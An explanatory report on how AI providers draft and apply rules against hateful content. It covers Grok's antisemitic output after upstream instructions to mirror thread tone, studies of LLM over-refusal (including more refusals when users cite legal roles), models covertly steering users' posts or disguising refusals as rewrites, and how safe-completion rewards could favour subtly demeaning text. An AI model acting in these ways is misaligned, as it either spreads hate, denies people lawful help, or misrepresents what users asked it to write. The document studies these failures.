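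xAI apologised on 12 July and published an explanation. It blamed an update to code "upstream" of the Grok account, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours this update had fed the account a set of old instructions. xAI ran experiments, removing instructions to see which ones mattered, and identified several. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. According to xAI, these led Grok to set aside its core values and go along with extremist posts in the thread.

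This account is plausible, because an instruction to echo the tone of a conversation will produce hatred when the conversation is hateful, but it is incomplete. A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's public system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed the line on 8 July. Elon Musk gave a simpler explanation, that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please. Outsiders cannot tell how much each instruction contributed, or whether a model with different training would have avoided hateful output despite them all.

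None of the instructions xAI named was to produce antisemitic content. A reviewer reading them one at a time might have approved every line, since being candid, engaging and attentive to context all sound harmless. The reviewer would have had to test the full set on hostile threads to see the problem.

The episode was harder to judge because xAI had no published rule. OpenAI argues that a clear public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. When GPT-4o became too flattering, people could see from OpenAI's own text that this was a mistake. xAI appealed to Grok's "core values", but it had no hate speech policy to check them against. Critics who blamed Musk's campaign against "woke" AI and defenders who blamed a coding error had no common standard for judging the posts.

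A ban announced during a scandal is also hard to verify. Four months later, Grok's posts about the Auschwitz gas chambers stayed online for three days. Either the ban did not cover Holocaust denial or it failed, and users could not know which without its text.

### The charge of American permissiveness

Critics make two opposite complaints about these policies. One is that American companies impose their country's permissive view of speech on everyone else. The other is that these companies forbid far more speech than American law does.

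The first complaint has some support in what the companies have written. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorsed "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. It also presented the Model Spec as a complete list of reasons for refusing, which implies that a model should write whatever the list does not rule out. The rule on hateful content does not mention denying atrocities, which French and German law treat as a separate offence. A model could treat an essay denying the Holocaust as an insult to Jews and refuse to write it, or treat it as a false claim about history and write it with a correction attached. That choice matters much more in France than in the United States, where such denial is legal.

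The second complaint accurately describes every policy in the table except xAI's. All four requests are for material that an American could lawfully write and publish, but OpenAI's rule probably bars Requests A and B, and it is unclear whether it bars D. The prohibitions on demeaning language and discriminatory practices look much more like an American employer's harassment policy than like the *Brandenburg* test. If American habits shaped these rules, workplace policies seem to have influenced them at least as much as Supreme Court decisions did.

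A company's home country also does not predict its position. Anthropic and xAI are both American, but in mid-2025 Anthropic prohibited the promotion of hateful behaviour and xAI had no such rule. Mistral, which operates under French law, used wording close to Anthropic's.

Being stricter than American law is not a fault in itself, since the First Amendment does not bind companies. The criticism is stronger against vague rules on a service with hundreds of millions of users, who may give up on lawful requests because they cannot tell what is allowed. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues are particularly concerned about companies refusing to produce lawful text that a user has explicitly requested. Helping a historian reconstruct an ugly argument gives the historian what they asked for and does not wrong them as an unprompted insult would.

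There is little evidence on whether people outside the United States accept these rules. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide in 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with the Model Spec and that the company made changes where they did not. That is more consultation than most providers have described. But people who broadly agree with a long document can still disagree sharply about one rule, and a worldwide total cannot show whether Germans and Americans want the same answer to Request A.

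Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argues that companies can more easily resist government pressure to remove legitimate speech if they have based their policies on international human rights standards rather than any one country's law. A provider facing a French prosecutor and an American purchasing office at once could cite such a standard to both, if it had written down whom its rule protects and why.

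## Writing rules that sort hateful requests from legitimate ones

A provider writing a rule on hateful content has six decisions to make: what harm the rule should prevent, which groups it covers, what a text must do to break it, which purposes excuse such a text, what counts as evidence of those purposes, and what the model does when that evidence is inconclusive. The order matters because each decision limits the next. For example, a drafter who starts with a list of banned words has decided what breaks the rule before deciding what harm it should prevent.

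### Six decisions in order

A rule should state the harm it is meant to prevent in one sentence that identifies who gets hurt and how. A company committed to restraint might write that people could use the model's text to threaten or organise attacks on others. A company committed to equal standing might write that members of a group could be surrounded by messages that they do not belong. This second harm, like the one Waldron describes, depends on publication. "Users may find the text offensive" is too broad to be useful, since it would cover an accurate history of slavery.

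The next step is to define the protected groups. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) quotes an OpenAI definition of hate speech that lists the same eight traits as Mistral's policy. It also quotes the definition in AILuminate, a safety benchmark, which, unlike most policies, gives examples of what is not protected. Under that definition, a model may demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. Such a list saves trainers from arguing about whether groups like landlords and football fans are protected. The drafter should also specify whether the rule covers refugees and immigrants, who share no single trait on most lists.

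A rule should also specify whether it protects majorities. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, Von Cossel (2026) analyzes a German post that called ethnic Germans subhuman "potatoes" and demanded their extermination. Section 130 of the German criminal code covers ethnic Germans as a group, but Von Cossel concludes that the post is not a crime under the provision, because a majority does not face the realistic threat of exclusion that a disturbance of the public peace requires. A company may prefer to protect everyone equally, as OpenAI does, but it should make that choice in the rule rather than leave it to whoever scores the training examples.

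The threshold works best as a set of yes-or-no questions. Zufall (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, found that people without legal training could label posts consistently once the legal test became a series of simple decisions. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) breaks down the definitions behind several hate speech datasets in the same way. Two of them depend on whether the text targets people for a group trait and whether it is abusive. For one of these datasets, HateCheck, both must be true of the same target, so a post that curses a politician and mentions Muslims neutrally does not count as hate speech. Under another definition, text can also qualify by justifying or celebrating serious harm to a group, even if it has no identifiable victim.

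A separate route of this kind matters for Request A, the Holocaust-denial essay. The essay could avoid insulting Jews altogether, so a drafter who wants to prohibit it should name genocide denial explicitly rather than stretch the meaning of "attack". But adding detail has unpredictable effects. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested definitions of varying detail as instructions to language models and found that more detail sometimes reduced missed hate speech and sometimes mainly reduced false alarms, so the drafter has to test each new clause on examples.

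Rules should exempt purposes rather than professions, because a model cannot check a press card and many people who study propaganda are not employed to do it. Analysis, teaching, reporting, counterspeech, fiction, legal work and content moderation cover most of the legitimate reasons for handling hateful text. Each exemption also needs a limit that is visible in the writing. For example, a leaflet from the 1930s should stay labelled as a quotation, and a racist character's lines should stay in a scene.

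A pasted chapter or a described scene is stronger evidence of purpose than the words "this is for a novel", mainly because it leads the model to write lines that answer another character and move a plot along, which are less useful as propaganda. Later requests are also evidence of purpose. A user who then asks the model to remove the character's name, shorten the speech to 280 characters and add hashtags is now asking for a social media post.

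Most people do not explain themselves to software, so a missing explanation should count for little. A plausible explanation should not count against the user, but it can. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, gave 1,000 harmless prompts about violence, crime and similar subjects to four small models that a law office could run on its own computers. When the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or counsel to a supreme court, refusals generally rose two- to twentyfold, except with Qwen 3, which hardly ever refused. The researchers also asked the models to extract information from Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 refused 19% of the paragraphs in English without the supreme-court claim and 69% with it. The models were small and the prompts did not concern hate speech, but the result is a warning to any provider that plans to reward users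 for giving context.

Some requests will remain unclear after all this, so the rule needs a default. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) applied Germany's defamation laws to tweets and counted a tweet as not punishable if a step in the legal test could not be decided. That default is sensible for criminal law, where a wrong conviction is worse than a wrong acquittal. A provider is not convicting anyone, so it can set its default by how easily the text could do harm. It might write text that would need reworking before publication, but hold back text that is ready to post. It would also have to decide whether to hold back by refusing, asking a question or giving a narrower answer.

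### What a model can see of the Rabat factors

A court applying the six Rabat factors usually knows who spoke, where, and to whom, but a model has only the conversation and any system prompt from the deployer.

| Factor | What the model can observe | What it usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Context** | General history; recent news, if it can search | Tension in the user's town this week |
| **Speaker** | What users say about themselves | Their real identity, office or influence |
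| **Intent** | The stated purpose and the changes the user asks for | Whether the stated purpose is true |
| **Content and form** | The wording, the style and how directly it urges action | Pictures or captions that the user adds later |
| **Extent** | The requested format and number of copies | Whether the user publishes it, and how many people read it |
| **Likelihood** | Any place, date or victim in the request | Whether the audience is ready to act |

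ARTICLE 19's *Prohibiting incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence* divides the extent of speech into three parts: how public it was, the means of spreading it, and its magnitude. The model can get some idea of the first two from a request for a flyer or a post, but it can rarely estimate magnitude, which the user may not know either.

A rule for a model therefore has to depend mainly on content, form and stated purpose, and use format and quantity as rough substitutes for reach. A party leader with a million followers and a man with twelve can type the same request, and the model will usually have to give them the same answer. That answer will be too lenient for the party leader or too strict for the man with twelve followers, compared with how a court would treat them.

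Deployers can fill some of these gaps. A company that runs an automatic posting tool knows that every output will be public, and one that runs a homework service knows roughly how old its users are. Deployers should put these facts in the system prompt, and the provider's rule should specify how the model uses them.

### Two sample rules

A company committed to tolerance as restraint could adopt this rule:

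> The model may write hateful opinions when a user asks for them. It must not help anyone threaten people, urge violence or other crimes against them, or abuse an identifiable private person. It must not write posts for publication under invented identities. If the purpose is unclear, the model writes the text unless it contains a threat or a call for violence.

A company committed to tolerance as equal standing could adopt this one:

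> The model must not write text that presents people as inferior, or as unfit to live in a society, because of race, ethnicity, nationality, caste, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation or disability. The rule protects majorities as well as minorities. The model also must not write text that denies or justifies a genocide. It may write either kind of text for analysis, teaching, reporting, counterspeech or fiction if the text itself makes that purpose clear. If the purpose is unclear, the model withholds text that is ready to publish.

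The restraint rule has no list of groups because it protects everybody from the same few acts. It also omits *Brandenburg*'s imminence requirement, since the model has no way to determine when anyone will read its output, so the rule is stricter than American law about calls for violence.

Both rules allow Request C, the student's summary of arguments against a minority's legal claims. Nothing in the restraint rule prohibits it, and the equal-standing rule exempts it as analysis even if some of the arguments deny the minority's standing. Both also allow Request D, the racist character's dialogue, but the equal-standing rule requires the lines to read as part of a scene. It would prohibit a two-page racist speech with no listener, setting or plot, which the restraint rule would permit.

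The rules give different results for Request A. The restraint rule lets the model write the Holocaust-denial essay because the essay urges no crime, although a separate rule on factual accuracy might still require a correction. The equal-standing rule prohibits the essay, whatever its tone. It would let the model give a history teacher short examples of denial with notes on how each one misleads, because the notes make the purpose clear.

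The rules differ again on Request B. The restraint rule allows a post asking parliament to expel a religious minority, but not one telling neighbours to drive the families out. The equal-standing rule prohibits both, however politely worded, because each presents the minority as unfit to live in the country. The post to parliament is the kind of campaign opinion that Dworkin would allow.

Small changes to a request can make the two rules give the same result again. For example, both prohibit writing fifty posts under invented names that call for expulsion, and both allow an essay arguing that a religion's doctrines are false.

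### Whether models can apply a legal definition

Either rule is useful only if a model can apply it. The closest evidence comes from studies that ask models whether existing posts break a law, a somewhat different task from deciding how to answer a request. Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, with legal experts labelling posts against eleven definitions. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) then found that models given the text of a law often failed to use it and relied more on what they had learned in their original training, which is a problem for anyone who drafts rules.

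Von Cossel's experiment tested six language models on 868 German posts for which two lay annotators had agreed on whether section 130(1) made the post a crime. The models were first given only a short question asking whether each post was punishable. They caught between 89% and 100% of the illegal posts, but only 28% to 37% of the posts they flagged were illegal. Giving them the statute, detailed definitions and instructions to reason step by step did not reliably help.

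Von Cossel then turned the offence into a tree of yes-or-no questions. The model answered each question separately, and ordinary software combined the answers. Of the posts flagged by the three best-balanced models, 80% to 86% were illegal, and the models caught 82% to 89% of all the illegal posts. The tree also kept the models to the offence being tested. Without the tree, most set-ups flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes merely for mentioning it, although a different paragraph of section 130 covers denial.

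There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Von Cossel is affiliated with the firm behind the method. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, the best model was right about only 62% of the posts it flagged, though that sample contained just nine illegal posts. A single wrong "no" to a required question in the tree is also enough to clear a post. GPT-5 mini, using the same tree, caught only 14% of the illegal posts in the main test.

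Gnadt and colleagues tested 3,263 German tweets against the laws on insult and defamation, which protect a person's honour, not a group's standing. Even in their best set-ups, four openly available models flagged too many tweets and missed 26% to 57% of the criminal ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 when given only the names of the offences and 0.716 when given worked examples and six separate legal questions. But Ludwig and colleagues found in 2025 that abstract descriptions of section 130 worked better than detailed ones, so dividing a rule into questions does not always help.

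Gnadt and colleagues recommend such models for sorting posts before human review. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, so it cannot wait for a reviewer. Reviewers can still help the provider find the clause that caused a mistake afterwards, which is much easier if the model answered separate questions than if it gave a single verdict.

### Where human judges disagree

Sometimes a model has no agreed answer to learn. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,061 annotators from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people from each country judged each of 1,580 English-language posts, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often,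 on 74.0%.

The researchers examined 400 of the disputed posts and found that sarcasm was the most common reason for disagreement. Local knowledge also mattered. The annotator groups from four countries labelled a joke about trees in Harlem as hateful, but the South African group did not, perhaps because some of its members did not know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood.

Nationality explains only part of the disagreement. When Lee and colleagues grouped annotators at random, regardless of country, the groups agreed on about 81% of posts, compared with an average of 78.8% for pairs of countries. The researchers had also looked for posts likely to contain hate speech, so people would probably disagree less often about ordinary posts.

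*Multi3Hate* (2024), a study of images combined with text, found a wider cultural gap. Chinese annotators called about 63% of the items hateful, and Americans 51%. Annotators within each of the five countries agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.39 and 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A rule against whatever people in the user's country consider hateful would therefore be hard to apply even within one country.

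Naming a country in a rule may also have little effect on a model. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean labels 74.7%, and naming the country in the question barely changed its accuracy. Newer models may adapt better, but a drafter should not assume that mentioning a country is enough. It is safer to have people from several countries judge the draft rule's examples, then write the company's chosen answer and reasons beside each one they disagree on.

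### Why most stops can be wrong

When violations are rare, most of the requests stopped by a filter that sounds accurate can be legitimate. Suppose that 5,000 of 1,000,000 requests (0.5%) break the rule. A filter that catches 95% of them stops 4,750. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 995,000, it stops 19,900 legitimate requests. Of the 24,650 requests it stops in total, only about 19% break the rule.

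Violations may be even rarer in practice. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, about 12% of the requests the same filter stops would be violations. People may ask chatbots for hateful text more or less often than they tweet it, so a provider needs to measure its own rate.

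Catching more violations would hardly improve these proportions. If the filter caught all 5,000, about 20% of the requests it stopped would be violations. To raise that share to half while still catching 95% of violations, the filter would have to cut its wrong flags from 2% of legitimate requests to slightly under 0.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to Von Cossel's results, which imply that about 9% of the posts in the main test were illegal. If only 0.5% had been illegal, even the best model would have been right about only around a quarter of the posts it flagged. Tonneau and colleagues observed this effect when they tested GPT-5.1 on their representative tweets. It caught much of the hate speech, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful.

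A second check on the flagged requests can help, and von Cossel proposes an inexpensive first screen followed by the tree. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the true violations and clears 90% of the false alarms. The system would then stop 4,275 requests correctly and 1,990 wrongly, so about 68% of its stops would be right, but missed violations would rise from 250 to 725. The improvement will be smaller if both checks misjudge the same requests, as they might with sarcasm. A company committed to restraint would probably accept the extra misses more readily than one committed to equal standing.

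### Who gets stopped by mistake

Wrongly blocked requests come mostly from people who have a good reason to use the same words as bigots. Keyword matching is the crudest cause. Tonneau and colleagues searched all 375 million public tweets from one day for nine phrases, such as "gas the jews", chosen because they seemed unambiguous. They found 90 matches, of which only five were violent hate speech. Keyword matching also misses many hateful requests, since a user can ask for the expulsion post in Request B without typing a slur.

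More sophisticated classifiers make related errors. Of the tweets the best classifiers scored as most hateful, 38% were offensive but did not target a protected group; they contained only swearing or aggression. Others quoted hate speech without endorsing it.

A rule that treats quoted hate speech as the user's own can block the people it is meant to protect. For example, a woman might paste in a colleague's message containing a racist slur and ask for help with a complaint. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that language models confuse using hateful words with quoting them, and so censor replies to hate speech. Instructions that taught the distinction reduced these errors. Drafters can help by applying the rule to what the model would write, so that hateful words in the user's message are not a violation in themselves.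 The input filter must do the same, or it will block the woman's request before it reaches the model.

Dialect causes another kind of error. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets labeled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Those classifiers are old, but commercial filters still deserve suspicion. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, reports that they flag both too much and too little when people write about groups or vary their language. The documentation for the Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI services did not explain how they defined "hate speech" in measurable terms, so customers could not compare a service's definition with their own rules.

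Members of a group may use a slur for themselves with pride, as Simon Tam did when he named his band The Slants. A ban on slurs would stop a chatbot from writing the band's concert poster. Allowing slurs only for members of the group would not work either, since the model cannot verify who is asking. A rule that prohibits slurs only when the text uses them to demean people avoids the question of identity. It would allow the poster even if the user had lied about being in the band, because the poster would demean nobody.

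## Choosing between refusal and counterspeech

Even with a precise rule against hateful text, a provider may not know how its model should respond to a request for it. The model could decline Request B, the post demanding a religious minority's expulsion, in one sentence, or decline and offer to help the user write to a legislator about immigration. If the rule permits the post, the model could write it and then argue against it.

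### Five possible replies

The table runs from the most restrictive reply to the least.

| Reply | Request B: post demanding expulsion | Request C: summary of arguments against a minority's legal claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare refusal** | One sentence declining to help | One sentence declining to help |
| **Refusal with reasons** | Declines, and explains that the model does not write demands to remove people because of their religion | Declines, and explains that some of the arguments may demean the minority |
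| **Refusal with an alternative** | Declines, and offers a post arguing for lower immigration or a history of religious expulsions | Declines, and offers a history of the minority's legal claims |
| **Compliance with context or rebuttal** | Writes the post, then explains to the user what expulsion would involve and why people oppose it | Summarises the arguments, with who makes each one and how opponents answer |
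| **Plain compliance** | Writes the post | Summarises the arguments |

If the post in Request B is addressed to parliament, a company committed to restraint would choose one of the last two replies, while a company committed to equal standing would choose one of the first three.

Both companies' rules allow Request C, so any of the first three replies to the student is an over-refusal. The offer of a legal history is the easiest to overlook because it looks helpful, but the student still can't prepare for the debate.

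A good summary identifies who makes each argument and which facts are in dispute, and most students would welcome that context. But adding a rebuttal after every point turns a summary of one side's case into an argument for the other. The model can instead summarise the arguments and offer to set out the replies separately.

### Rebuttals to the user and rebuttals in the user's text

When the model writes the post in Request B and then disagrees with it, the user can ignore the disagreement and publish the post. If the model puts its disagreement into the post itself, it changes what the user tells other people.

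Suppose a user asks for a post demanding a group's expulsion and gets one calling for "respectful dialogue between communities". If the user notices, the reply is a disguised refusal, which is worse than an open one because the user has to work out what happened. If the user doesn't notice, perhaps because they read the post's language badly, they publish an opinion they don't hold and their readers are misled too.

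Models can change a user's message even when nobody intends them to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the original voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored how far each text favoured or opposed its topic. All the models shifted the opinions expressed in the texts, for example towards gun control and against atheism. In simulations on real social network data, the shifts grew as people influenced one another. The simulations rely on a mathematical model of how opinions spread, so they are weaker evidence than the shifts measured in the texts.

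Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested Grok with the published instructions for X's "Explain this post" feature, which adds context for readers. On abortion, the added context supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to a single guideline from X. A provider that asks for "balanced context" on hateful posts could accidentally produce a similar slant.

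The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* found that the models it tested rarely refused outright to write about contested political subjects. It also found modest evidence of "soft moderation", in which a model adds unprompted arguments against what the user asked for. Most models were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post in the user's voice. That caution makes sense for a post that is ready to publish, as long as the user can see that the model is being cautious.

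A provider can prevent most problems with counterspeech by having the model put any rebuttal outside the requested text, label it, and flag any change to the user's meaning. Teaching material is an exception, because a history teacher who asks for examples of Holocaust denial usually wants a correction beside each one.

### Answering people who post hate

Brandeis's remedy of more speech assumes that speech can work in time, and researchers have tested this by replying to people who post hate. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner et al., 2021) studied 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had sent racist or xenophobic messages. It randomly assigned each user an appeal to empathy, a warning about consequences, a joke or no reply. An appeal to empathy might tell the user that the post is very painful for Jewish people to read.

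Appeals to empathy increased deletion of the original tweets by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Both effects are small. The Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* reports that the second effect amounts to about one-third fewer xenophobic tweets. Neither jokes nor warnings had a consistent effect.

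A later experiment found a similar result for deletions but not for future behaviour. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, studied the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets in the United States. Of the senders who received no reply, 5.1% deleted the tweet. Replies that simply expressed disapproval raised this to 6.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Replies that encouraged senders to take the minority's perspective raised it to 8.7%, or about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. The researchers found no clear change in how much xenophobia the senders posted over the following four weeks. Of the senders' 418 answers, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account that had replied.

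People wrote the replies in that experiment. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested whether a language model could do better by tailoring each reply to the post. In June and July 2024, the researchers assigned 2,664 users who had posted hate on X to one of five groups. Two groups received replies written by Meta's Llama 3, one appealing to empathy and the other warning of consequences. Two more received stock messages with the same aims, and the fifth received no reply.

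Only 3.7% of users deleted their post after Llama appealed to empathy, compared with 7.1% of those who got no reply. The stock warning worked best, reducing hateful posts over the next two weeks by about one per user, from an average of nine. Llama's tailored warnings did significantly worse.

This nearly reverses the 2021 result, in which empathy worked and warnings did not. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile, and that people may have recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and resented them. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared four kinds of reply with no reply on three outcomes, and only two of those twelve comparisons were statistically significant. A provider shouldn't base a policy on either experiment alone.

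Counterspeech may affect the audience more than the author. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues posted 753 automatically generated replies under Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees (*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, 2023). Engagement fell by more than 20% on tweets with at least ten views. In the perspective experiment, likes per xenophobic tweet fell from about 2.0 to 0.9, though that result was no longer statistically significant after Gennaro and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes. A private chat has no audience, so a chatbot that argues with its user can influence only that user.

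Tone matters too, but the evidence doesn't point to one best style. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter and found the least hate after replies that stated a plain opinion without insults, even if they contained no facts. The study was observational, so calmer discussions may simply have attracted calmer replies.

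Tailoring counterspeech is no more reliable. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, compared 36 ways of generating replies to toxic Reddit comments. Human judges found the replies more persuasive when the model was given the conversation and the commenter's earlier posts, but several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. The judges were rating replies to other people, so their ratings don't show that the replies would change anyone's behaviour. A 2023 review, *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, had already concluded that results depend heavily on who speaks, whom the hate targets and how researchers measure success, and that counterspeech can encourage more hate.

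### Arguing with people who came to talk

A chatbot user has started the conversation and knows that a machine is answering, unlike a stranger who gets an unexpected reply on X. The closest evidence for this setting comes from experiments in which a model argues with people about conspiracy theories they believe. In 2024, these conversations reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two sets of results, which are unusually large effects for this kind of research.

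Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the test with 2,193 American adults to find out why it works. Each participant described a conspiracy theory and the evidence for it. A model condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with the model.

In the first experiment, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

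- When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the fall shrank from 10.9 points to 3.8.
- When they told it to inform rather than persuade, the fall was 11.6 points.
- When they warned participants that the model would try to change their minds, it was 9.1.
- When they asked for replies as short as possible, it was 13.8.

Only the first of these differed clearly from the standard conversation. But the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so a warning might still reduce the effect somewhat.

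In the second experiment, which used the newer GPT-5.2, confidence fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who chatted about something unrelated. A single tailored message lowered it by 11.8 points. That is encouraging for a provider, because a chatbot can add one factual message to a reply without drawing the user into a debate. Still, only 23% of participants who began on the believing side of the scale ended on the doubting side.

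These results apply best to Request A, the Holocaust-denial essay. A user who believes the gas chambers were for disinfecting clothes is wrong about a matter of fact, and a model can answer with evidence. Request B is harder to answer this way. Evidence can correct a false belief about how much crime a minority commits, but it may have no effect on somebody who thinks the country should belong to one religion. The participants had also agreed to discuss their beliefs in a paid study, whereas a user who only wants a post written may end the conversation.

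Models can persuade people on political questions as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. On British policy questions, the AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. It was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

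Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. A chatbot's rebuttal could therefore persuade users even if it is wrong, so the provider has to check its accuracy instead of relying on users to object.

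The effects also fade, so one good argument from a chatbot is unlikely to change a committed bigot's views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

### How people take refusals and lectures

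People generally dislike a bare refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier user studies. In the 2024 study, people often found brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than replies that informed or redirected them. In the 2025 study, participants preferred safe general information to a direct refusal without an explanation. Both studies measured opinions of the replies, so they can't show whether a refused user gives up, rewords the request or moves to a more permissive chatbot.

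Explaining a refusal can also cause resentment, depending on the reason given. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the refusals. About 70% gave an ethical reason, such as the request being harmful or improper, 23% gave no reason, and only 6% cited the model's own rules. Models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never did. The researchers worry that this style shames or provokes people, but they did not test it on users.

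Giving an ethical reason for refusing a hateful request may wrongly accuse the user. A model that calls Request B hateful may be addressing a propagandist or a content moderator who needs a test example. A reason based on the rule, such as "I don't write posts calling for people to be expelled because of their religion", is accurate in both cases and accuses nobody. It can sound as though the company is using the rule to avoid explaining itself, but one more sentence on the harm the rule is meant to prevent would fix that.

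Unrequested persuasion can also irritate people. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that participants in both the United States and Britain saw political outreach that aimed to persuade as less acceptable and as a greater threat to their freedom. This is compatible with the conspiracy experiment, where a warning about the model's aim made no clear difference to its effect, because people can resent an argument and still be moved by it. A provider that measures only satisfaction or only changes in belief would miss one of these effects.

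### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it. In August 2025 it described a different method, used for GPT-5, which judges the reply instead of guessing the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that the old training made models depend too much on how a request sounded. The earlier model o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting a firework compound when asked in technical language, but refused when asked for the same details more bluntly.

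Training has two stages. In the first, the model sees a request together with OpenAI's policy on the subject and learns to choose one of three replies: a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail (the "safe completion"), or a refusal with a brief reason and an alternative. In the second stage, the model practises, and other models score its replies from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is the two multiplied together:

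*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, the choices for Request B under OpenAI's rule on hateful content might look like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full post | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal with an offer to write a post for lower immigration | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

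The bare refusal earns little reward despite being perfectly safe, so training pushes the model towards offering something. But a politely worded post that still demeans the minority might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, for a reward of 0.63, slightly more than the refusal with an offer. If the safety scorer rates such a post as a minor violation, the model can learn to write posts like it.

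OpenAI's results do not suggest that this happened on a large scale. Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, on subjects that included hate speech. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On malicious prompts, the model trained with the new method was about as safe overall and scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It was also safer on malicious prompts about hate.

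Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition. Human reviewers, a more independent check, judged the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, with similar safety. But they saw only prompts about illicit behaviour, so their judgments may not hold for hateful text.

Applying the method to hate speech raises a deeper problem. A model can explain in general terms how thieves steal cars and leave out the steps a thief would need. But the harm in Request B comes from its message, which a vaguer demand for expulsion would still convey. Requests for hateful text therefore often have no safe partial answer, and the method mostly produces a better refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues that narrower goal directly by keeping the model's refusals and steering their wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

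The model has more options with Request A. It can decline to write a persuasive denial essay and instead explain what deniers claim, why the claims are false and how historians know, so a curious user still gets almost all the information without the propaganda.

### The company as advocate

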